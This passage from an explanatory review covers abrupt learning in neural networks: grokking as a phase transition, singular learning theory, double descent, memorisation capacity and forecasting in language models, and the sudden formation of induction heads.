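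A steep curve from a single network cannot establish either kind of phase transition, because the definition concerns what happens as the system gets larger. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's text and tracked the words it produced. They report that several measures of its vocabulary changed abruptly early in training, when real words replaced fragments, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is evidence of a rapid change, but because they tested only one model size, it doesn't show that the change would sharpen into a discontinuity as the model gets larger.

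### Mean-field theory of grokking

Some simplified models of grokking can be solved exactly. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) derived formulas for the probability of grokking, the distribution of grokking times and the exponents that describe behaviour near the transition in two such models. Rubin and colleagues point out that earlier calculations of this kind mostly involved networks with one trainable layer, which have little room to learn new representations.

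Rubin and colleagues therefore analysed networks with two trainable layers. They used mean-field theory, which reduces the problem to one typical neuron by replacing the combined influence of all the others with an average. Their order parameter is the overlap between that neuron's incoming weights and the direction in the input that determines the correct answer.

In their first model, the answer is a linear function of the input's component along this direction plus a smaller cubic term. The theory gives three phases as the amount of data rises or the noise in training falls:

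1. Every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. The neurons adapt somewhat to the task, and the network learns much of the linear part.
2. Some neurons settle at an overlap near 1 or −1 while the rest stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialised neurons to droplets of water forming in vapour.
3. All the neurons have specialised.

To test the predicted start of the second phase, they trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, increasing the width, number of inputs and amount of data together. The networks began to learn the cubic term at about the predicted noise level, and the change was sharper at larger sizes. The smallest networks learned part of the cubic term from 3,000 examples, whereas a comparable method with fixed features would need about half a million.

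An individual neuron is in one state or the other, but the share of specialised neurons can grow gradually. In a separate calculation for addition modulo 401, the network's error stays constant until the mixed phase begins, then falls by about 30% during that phase. The error curve bends sharply at the start of the phase but does not jump. Even a first-order transition can therefore change the network's overall behaviour gradually.

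The theory leaves out the plateau in training time and the gap between training and test performance, two features that define grokking in the usual sense. It has no plateau because it describes networks that have trained until their statistics stop changing, and it varies data, noise or width instead of training time. Its main approximation removes the gap, but Rubin and colleagues checked separately that the same feature learning occurs with limited data, where the gap is present. The addition calculation also relies on an unusual extra form of weight decay, which they chose to make the mathematics tractable.

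### Testing for a transition at several sizes

Bi and colleagues used trained transformers to run the kind of comparison that the physical definition requires. They treated the modulus $p$ as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. In their main experiment, they trained 50 networks for each pairing of modulus and training share, using 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and 10 training shares.

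Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representations are. They fed held-out sums to each network, found the independent directions in which the activations varied, and calculated

$$m = \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{variance in the five largest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}\right).$$

A network that represents numbers with a few regular waves should have a high $m$. Unlike the progress measures for the addition circuit, $m$ can be computed without knowing which waves the network uses.

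They then made three checks, any of which could have counted against a transition. As $p$ increased, the change in $m$ became steeper. Next, they computed a statistic that describes the shape of the distribution of $m$ across the 50 seeds,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over seeds. At a genuine transition, $U$ should have the same value for every system size, so curves for different sizes should cross at a common point. They crossed close together, at a training share of about 0.39. Finally, the variation between seeds near this point kept growing with $p$, as it should at a transition. If the change were merely a smooth crossover, the variation should level off.

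A second experiment used six primes from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced training shares. The crossings clustered more tightly, around 0.42, and the evidence against levelling off became stronger. Bi and colleagues measured that evidence with the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well formulas fit the same data. The difference between the two formulas' scores rose from 11.4 to 16.8, and a difference above 10 usually counts as strong support. But they compared continued growth with only one formula for levelling off, and the largest prime in the second experiment was less than three times the smallest.

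They could not tell which kind of transition it was. For the two largest primes, $U$ became negative, which suggests a first-order transition. In that case, some seeds should end in one state and some in the other, but the values of $m$ formed a single group.

Bi and colleagues averaged $m$ over the last part of each run, so the transition they report is between datasets of different sizes. It does not show that the jump during a single run is a phase transition. The cut-off of 40,000 steps may also affect the boundary, because a network that would have grokked later counts as one that did not. With 40% of the table, 40,000 steps allow about 18,000 passes through the data when $p$ is 53 but only about 325 when $p$ is 397. The network's size stayed fixed as $p$ grew.

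*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) compared networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, during training. It treats a large correction as the start of an avalanche that spreads to other weights, and measures how the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights $N$, using the scaling $N^D$. The exponent $D$ rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards, and was about 1 for random corrections. However, the task has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so there was no delay between memorising and generalising. Wang reports that in a companion study $D$ also crossed 1 in modular addition with separate test data.

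### Grokking as the settling of a glass

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that grokking works like the slow relaxation of a glass, which needs no transition point. A liquid that cools too quickly forms a glass because its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement. They may then move slowly towards a more stable one. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the positions of the molecules and the training loss to the energy. Memorisation corresponds to the rapid cooling, and generalisation to the slow settling that follows.

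The comparison suggests that a less hasty training method should avoid the delay. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports testing this with WanD, an experimental method adapted from a technique for simulating molecules. WanD eliminated grokking and found solutions that generalised despite large weights, which is further evidence that generalisation does not require a small weight norm.

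Bi and colleagues argue that a general slowdown would not naturally produce curves that cross at a shared point, or variation that keeps growing with size. This only weakly challenges the glass account of a single run, because they compared final states and the glass account describes how a network reaches its final state. A network could settle slowly, like a glass, into a final state that depends sharply on the amount of data.

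### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, precisely defines a phase transition in learning, even for a network of fixed size. It considers every possible setting of the weights instead of following one network through training. Each setting has a Bayesian probability that depends on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. In a phase transition, most of the probability moves from one region of weight space to another as the number of examples $n$ increases.

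Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, explain how to predict these moves. Each region has a free energy $F$, which is lower when the region holds more probability. Leaving out smaller terms,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the best solution in the region and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient.

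The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. The volume of weight settings around a solution whose loss is higher by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller reduces this volume by a factor of $10^{10}$ if $\lambda$ is 5, and by a factor of $10^{40}$ if $\lambda$ is 20. In simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. Two solutions in the same network can therefore have very different values of $\lambda$.

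With few examples, a solution with a low $\lambda$ can hold most of the probability despite a higher loss. The term $nL$ grows faster than $\lambda \ln n$, so the more accurate solution eventually takes over. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 5, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 20:

| Examples | $F$, simple solution | $F$, complex solution | More probable |
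|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81 | 149 | Simple |
| 2,325 | 271 | 271 | Equal |
| 5,000 | 543 | 420 | Complex |

The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so the switch is fast even though both free energies change smoothly. At 2,225 examples the simple solution is about 78 times as probable as the complex one, and at 2,425 the complex one is about 77 times as probable. The terms omitted from the formula can shift the switching point, especially when there are few examples.

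Grokking does not fit this pattern neatly. If a memorising and a generalising solution both fit the training data perfectly, their training losses are equal, and the formula favours the one with the lower $\lambda$ without any need for a switch. Even if that is the generalising solution, the formula does not explain why the network takes so long to reach it, because the delay depends on how training changes the weights over time.

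### When Bayesian switches and training jumps do not coincide

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in a network small enough to analyse almost completely. The network receives six numbers, all but one of them zero, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the six. The weights for each input can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and in the best solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons.

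A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, with a loss of 0.069 and a $\lambda$ of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.048 and a $\lambda$ of 8.5. The extra corner fixes three more parameters, which adds 3/2 to $\lambda$. The theory predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the pentagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the Bayesian distribution, they found that the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples.

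They then trained the network in the ordinary way on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus close to the losses of the polygon solutions they had identified earlier. The estimated $\lambda$ also changed in steps, rising whenever the loss dropped. These plateaus have the same basic cause as the one in the two-weight network. The weights are near a point where the corrections vanish, so they take a long time to move away.

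The Bayesian calculation favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples, but ordinary training never went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Chen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of change are not necessarily connected. The Bayesian calculation compares two regions but does not take into account whether there is a path between them. The regions may be far apart, or separated by weight settings with a high loss, so that training is very unlikely to cross from one to the other.

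They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training jumps between two solutions, the Bayesian preference also switches between those two at some number of examples. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for two. They started many runs near a high-loss square solution to make the jumps easier to see.

The hypothesis describes which jumps are possible but does not predict when they will happen. Bayesian switches depend on the number of examples, while these training runs used a fixed dataset and jumped after different numbers of steps. In this experiment, the estimated $\lambda$ rose as the loss fell, so it described each jump but gave little warning of it. Some researchers have proposed $\lambda$ as a general warning sign because they can estimate it in much larger networks without knowing what the solutions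 look like.

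## Is there a threshold at which memorisation gives way to generalisation?

A network's weights can memorise only a limited amount of data. If the training data exceed that limit, the network has to leave some examples unlearned or learn patterns that many examples share. Generalisation might therefore begin at a predictable ratio of data to network size. This threshold would differ from Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, which depends on whether memorising or generalising needs larger weights.

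### Double descent

As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. The peak usually comes where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. A similar peak can appear when the model stays the same size and the dataset grows, so for a while more data makes the model worse.

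A linear model shows why. Suppose it has $p$ weights and $n$ training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, the training answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data as well as possible. On average, the noise adds this much to the test error:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ if } n < p-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ if } n > p+1.$$

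With 100 weights, this gives:

| Training examples | Added test error (multiples of $\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |

With 50 examples, many settings of the weights fit the data, and some of them are small. With nearly 100, there is little freedom left in choosing the weights, and fitting the noise exactly usually takes very large ones. With 200, the model cannot fit all the noise, and much of the noise therefore averages out. The model acquires no new skill at the peak.

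Test loss can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. Chou and colleagues traced one reported case to a non-standard training recipe.

### From storing examples to storing features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examines what a small network stores on either side of such a peak. The network is a larger version of the one in which Chen and colleagues found pentagons and hexagons. It compresses 10,000 numbers, called features, into two and is trained to reconstruct the originals. Each feature is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example has about ten nonzero features. The researchers trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes.

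The network compresses each input into two numbers, so its features and training examples can be plotted in a plane. With few training examples, the features looked randomly scattered, but the compressed examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995.

To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the available space each example had to itself. If $h_i$ is the compressed version of example $i$, and $\hat h_i$ is the same arrow scaled to length 1, the measure is

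$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

For a training example, this quantity equals 1 if no other example shares its direction, and $2/T$ if $T$ examples share the two dimensions equally. The researchers calculated the same quantity for the features. In small datasets, the values were about $2/T$ for the examples and small for the features. In large datasets, five features had large values, while all other features and the examples had small ones. At intermediate sizes, the results were messy and the average test loss peaked.

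Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three ranges, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Nobody found the reason for the difference. Changing the weight decay did not move the threshold, but making the features rarer did. The networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, although this rule was less exact for networks that compressed to more than two numbers. The threshold in this experiment therefore seems to depend on having enough evidence about each feature.

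Later work reinterpreted the messy range. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), preliminary notes from Anthropic, the AI company where Henighan and colleagues did this research, attributes it to training that failed to find the best solution. When the researchers tried a variety of learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and general features gave the lowest beyond that. The best solution changes abruptly at this point, as in a first-order phase transition.

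Before the sharp switch, though, the memorising solution had been changing gradually. Above about 1,000 examples, it increasingly stored clusters of similar examples instead of individual ones. These clusters are not the general features, so it is unclear whether they count as progress towards them. The original networks had also switched to general features at around 10,000 examples or fewer, long before these gave the lowest possible training loss. The observed threshold can therefore depend on which solutions training finds.

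### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure storage by compression. A model has stored information about a text if someone with access to the model could write that text down in fewer bits. To avoid counting general knowledge, such as grammar or arithmetic, they compare the model with a reference model that represents the general patterns in the data. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives a text $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's probability, the number of bits stored about that text is

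$$\log_2\frac{\max\big(p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

They first trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a whole string takes 704. If a trained network gives a string a probability of $2^{-100}$, it has stored 604 of those bits.

The networks stored small datasets completely. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose to a plateau roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Individual 16-bit networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94.

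A network with a million parameters can therefore hold about 3.6 million bits, or some 5,100 of these strings. If it trains on 10,000 strings, it can store only about half the information in them.

Morris and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of web text, which does contain patterns. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network without room to store examples separately has to reuse what the examples have in common. With enough data, the networks reproduced passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so generalisation could explain why they reproduced the training passages.

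Morris and colleagues use "grokking" for the change from memorisation to generalisation, but they compared separate networks trained on different amounts of data instead of following one network through training.

Large language models are far beyond this threshold. One model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, but its training text takes up about 7,000 gigabytes. Crossing the threshold is therefore unlikely to explain abilities that appear between one large model and the next.

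Other estimates of capacity are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter in a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether a model's storage capacity is proportional to its size. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. However, every new person or place in the data also needed its own entry in the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment. Counting the embedding parameters, capacity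 levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, which is compatible with capacity being roughly proportional to size.

Basareh and colleagues also found that the networks had to be much wider if they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Measured capacity therefore depends on the training method as well as the network.

### When capacity is not the deciding factor

If memorising requires enough capacity, grokking might begin at the network size where memorising first becomes possible. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on modular division, training networks on half of each table. They estimated that their networks could store 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so storing them would take about 55,000 parameters.

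Yet some networks with spare capacity generalised without any delay. Song and Ye therefore measured how long networks of each size took to learn division and how long they took to memorise the same number of random answers. Small networks learned division faster than they memorised random answers. As the networks got larger, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and grokking became consistent near the size where memorising became faster. Across ten moduli, the sizes predicted from this crossover had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the actual sizes, although grokking typically began at a size 32% below the prediction.

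The time needed to memorise rose exponentially with the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. According to the fitted formula, filling half the capacity takes about 85 times as many passes through the data as filling a tenth. A network can therefore have enough capacity to memorise the data but generalise before it has had time to do so.

Song and Ye used their fitted curves to predict that no network would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. But they found consistent grokking in five cases at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. Consistent grokking did disappear at larger moduli, as predicted, but the limit was higher than predicted. The predictions also need recalibrating for each training method, and the tests with deeper networks and different starting weights were inconclusive.

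These results support the broader proposal in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) that all three phenomena come from competition between memorising and generalising circuits. But Song and Ye tested this proposal only for grokking in small networks.

### Verbatim memorisation in language models

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-Neo models with the beginnings of training passages and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, the share of passages continued correctly rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

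The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage was repeated in the training data. It rose with prompt length too, and the largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These shares overstate memorisation in ordinary text, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many repeated passages. A GPT-2 model trained on different text completed only 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memorisation.

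Requiring 50 correct tokens in a row can make gradual improvement look sudden. The overall memorisation curve is still smooth, probably because different passages meet this requirement at different model sizes. The curve therefore does not show which passages a larger model will memorise.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to predict this for individual passages. They used the Pythia models, which all saw the same data in the same order, and counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue it exactly for 32 tokens. They then compared the smaller models with the 12-billion-parameter one. The last column below follows from their figures:

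| Smaller model | Its memorised passages that the 12B model also memorised | The 12B model's memorised passages that it had memorised | Number memorised, relative to the 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 96% | 20% | 21% |
| 410 million | 94% | 40% | 43% |
| 1.4 billion | 93% | 55% | 60% |
| 6.9 billion | 88% | 80% | 90% |

A large model will almost certainly memorise a passage that a small one has memorised, but a small model's failure to memorise a passage is only weak evidence that the large one will fail too. Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorization" for cases where only large models memorise a passage. Partly trained versions of the large model were not much better predictors. About a sixth of the way through training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the early passages that it had memorised by the end.

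The last column suggests that the forecasts fail because the small models memorise fewer passages than the large one. The large model also memorises most of the passages that the small ones do. A measure that counts partly memorised passages might therefore give earlier warning.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found an early warning of memorisation within training runs. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss on passages that it would later memorise separated from the loss on other passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000 of about 143,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in those passages, but it passed the all-or-nothing test of reproducing a passage in full for a much smaller share of them.

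At that step, the loss alone predicted with 84% accuracy which passages the finished model would memorise. Eichin and colleagues raised this to 91% by adding measurements of how training updates affected each passage, including whether an update from the passage itself would help the model predict it and whether updates from other text would undo that learning. The study used only 128 passages, half of them memorised. Memorised passages are much rarer in real training data, so the same method would produce many more false alarms there.

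Forecasting memorisation is easier when developers fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller dataset). In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how compressible each passage was, how improbable it was under the original model, and how much one training step on it would reduce its loss. They used one earlier fine-tuning run to learn how these measurements relate to memorisation.

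On general web text, the 1% of passages ranked as most at risk contained 92–99% of those that three different models later memorised. Most of the flagged passages were still not memorised, because memorisation was so rare. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the top 1% contained less than a tenth of the memorised passages.

### Facts that follow a plateau

To know a fact rather than just recite a passage, a model has to answer correctly when the wording changes. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which answers were common. Their performance then plateaued before they learned facts about individual people. During the plateau, the models formed attention circuits for recalling facts. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data much more often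 than others.

This resembles hidden progress, because the model builds the means of recalling facts before its answers improve. Unlike in grokking, however, the plateau does not separate memorisation from generalisation, because the invented facts can only be memorised.

Larger models can also change late in ordinary training. *Pythia* (2023) reports that, after about 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in the training data. This relationship was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models.

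### Does grokking happen during pretraining?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model sees most passages about once and never fits all of them perfectly, so pretraining as a whole cannot meet the usual definition of grokking. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its training data. This leaves open whether particular skills or kinds of text go through something similar to grokking.

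Language models can grok when they see the same facts many times. Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two of them. For example, if one fact gives a person's spouse and another gives the spouse's birthplace, the model should be able to infer where the person's spouse was born. The models learned to draw new conclusions only long after they had fitted the training data, and they still failed when the individual facts had never appeared in any combination during training. The ratio of conclusions to individual facts mattered more than the total amount of data, so dataset size alone does not determine the threshold here either.

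Ziyue Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about one pass through its data. In each layer, a router chooses which of several small networks, called experts, will process each token. Li and colleagues tracked the routes that training examples took through these experts. After the loss on some groups of examples had levelled off, the routes kept becoming more alike and performance on related tests kept improving. Different groups reached this stage at different times, so a smooth overall loss could hide many separate delays.

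This is evidence that the model keeps changing internally after the training loss stops improving, and the routes can be measured without test data. But a levelled-off loss does not mean that the model fits its training data perfectly, and the new text it was still reading could also explain the better test scores. The Pythia results fit the idea of a clean switch from memorising to generalising even less well, because basic grammar and verbatim memory developed at the same time in the model tested. Eichin and colleagues found that its scores on a grammar test levelled off at around step 10,000, when it could already predict most of the tokens in the passages it would memorise.

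## Do attention circuits form suddenly or gradually?

A language model's training loss usually falls in a smooth curve, but transformers with at least two layers show a small bump early in training, where the loss briefly falls faster. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during this bump, and researchers often cite their result as evidence that a language model's internals can change suddenly. Later experiments studied the circuit's components separately to see whether they also change suddenly.

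### How an induction head works

An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word.

1. At every position, the previous-token head looks one token back and copies what it finds there. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before it.
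2. At the final "cat", the induction head searches for positions whose previous token was "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The rule works for any tokens, so researchers test for induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice. A single layer is not enough to implement the rule, because a head's attention depends on comparing the contents of two positions, and without the previous-token head in an earlier layer, the position of "sat" contains no information about "cat".

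Real induction heads do more than follow this simple rule. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports replacing the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised versions. Perfect attention to the previous token reproduced 99% of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. A simple matching rule reproduced only about 65% of the induction head's effect, or 75% when it could also match two tokens in a row.

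### One narrow window of training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In the models with more than one layer, the bump came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, though their description of the small models puts it at 1 to 3 billion. For the large models, this was 1–2% of the way through training. Before the bump, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 below. This means the probability a model typically gave the correct token was at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th before the bump, and about 1.5 times as high after it.

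To detect induction heads, the researchers measured how much of its attention each head gave to the token an induction head should attend to in a repeated random sequence. In the same window, this score rose abruptly for some heads in every model except those with one layer.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

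All these changes happened at the same time, so none of them could serve as an early sign of the others. The small models' snapshots were about 50 million tokens apart, so dozens of them fall inside the window. Most of the large models have only one snapshot inside it, at about 4.3 billion tokens, and the snapshots before and after it are at 2.1 and 8.6 billion. Their induction heads could have formed steadily over a few billion tokens, and the change would still look sudden on the graph.

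### Moving the window and removing the heads

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer to make these heads easier to form. When an attention head searches earlier positions, it compares what it is looking for with a list of numbers at each position, called a key. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key from the position before it:

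$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training adjusts $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is always between 0 and 1. Each position now contains information about the previous token from the start, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change made the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models never make, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual.

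The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from the small models. In those without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement due to earlier text, from the start of the window to the end of training. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head also disturbs the MLPs that use its output. The researchers did not run these tests on the large models.

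Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence that induction heads are responsible for models' ability to use earlier text:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the work | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of the work | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

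They also suggest that, in the large models, the window may instead be when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers. Many kinds of circuit might then appear at once, and induction heads might only be the easiest to recognise. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each model was trained only once and most of them saw the same text in the same order. However, the window also appeared when the researchers trained small models on a different dataset of only books.

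### Steps that the network learns in order

These experiments show that induction heads matter, but don't explain why they appear so quickly. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied this question in a network with two attention layers and one head in each. The network receives eight items, each followed by a label, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. In many training sequences, the items are new and their labels random, so the network can only find the answer by using the labels earlier in the sequence.

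Accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the sequence instead of all 32 possible labels, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%.

Reddy tracked four quantities in six runs. Two rose during the slow phase: the probability of answering with a label from the sequence, and the share of attention that went to labels. The other two, attention to the previous token in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second, measured the induction circuit. Both stayed flat until accuracy jumped, then rose with it. Monitoring the circuit's attention patterns would therefore have given no warning of the jump. The first two quantities rose before the jump, but they measure a cruder strategy that a network can learn without ever learning the better one.

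A simplified version of the network explains the order. It has three adjustable values: $\beta$ is the strength of attention to the previous token, $\alpha$ is the strength of the matching in the second layer, and $\xi$ is how well the output stage turns a label it receives into the corresponding answer. With $N$ labels in the sequence and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\ln\!\big(1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\big),$$

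where

$$z=\xi\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad z'=\xi\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are not in the sequence.

All three values start at zero, where only $\xi$ receives a correction, because raising it helps the network rule out labels that are not in the sequence. The correction to $\alpha$ is proportional to $\xi$ while $\xi$ is small, so matching cannot begin to improve until the output stage has. The correction to $\beta$ likewise depends on $\alpha$. As $\xi$ slowly grows, the network eventually reaches a steep part of the loss, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow quickly.

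If all the possible labels appear in every sequence, $L$ equals $N$ and the last term of the loss disappears. The network then gains nothing from ruling out absent labels, and all three corrections are zero at the start. Reddy tested this case with eight labels that each appeared once. Only two of six runs learned to find the right label, while the other four settled on a worse solution. The slow phase therefore seems to help the jump happen.

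The rising attention to labels reliably preceded the jump but was not essential to it. When Reddy prevented the second layer of the simplified network from favouring labels over items, the jump still happened.

Large language models may not need the slow phase. Many use the same weights to read and predict tokens, which Reddy suggests could align the output stage from the start.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

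*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the components more directly by controlling them during training. A two-layer network was given two labelled images of handwritten characters and then had to label a third image of one of the two characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next. Accuracy levelled off at 50% while the network was choosing between the two labels it had just been given, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

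The researchers trained the network again with parts of the induction circuit already working perfectly from the first step. They call this clamping. It shows how the remaining parts learn when they don't have to wait for the rest:

| Working from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
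| The whole previous-token layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The network needs three components, which pass information about the previous token forward, match the current item against that information, and copy the resulting label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the matching and mostly assumed that copying was easy. The plateau largely disappeared when the network had only one component left to learn, but returned when it had two or more.

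This resembles the network with two weights, where each weight's correction is proportional to the other weight. Singh and colleagues extended that kind of model to a product of three quantities and got the same pattern. The loss had a plateau unless two of the three were fixed at their final values.

The result explains the jump without requiring any component to be inherently abrupt. In an ordinary training run, though, each of the three components depends on the others' progress, so it can itself plateau and then rise steeply, as the attention patterns did in Reddy's network.

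Clamping also helps explain when the jump happens. Increasing the number of characters or labels delayed it. More characters made matching slower to learn but not copying, while more labels made copying much slower to learn but not matching. Each component also learned much faster alone than the whole circuit did, so Singh and colleagues suggest that short experiments on single components might indicate how a change in the data will affect a long training run. Unlike a progress measure, such a forecast would use separate experiments instead of signs in the run itself. This approach has been tried only in this small network, where the researchers knew the circuit in advance.

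The same experiments show that removing heads one at a time can understate a head's importance. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that head could reach 98% accuracy by itself. The network could also learn the task with any one of the eight heads alone, though the jump then came later.

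### A simpler solution can delay the circuit

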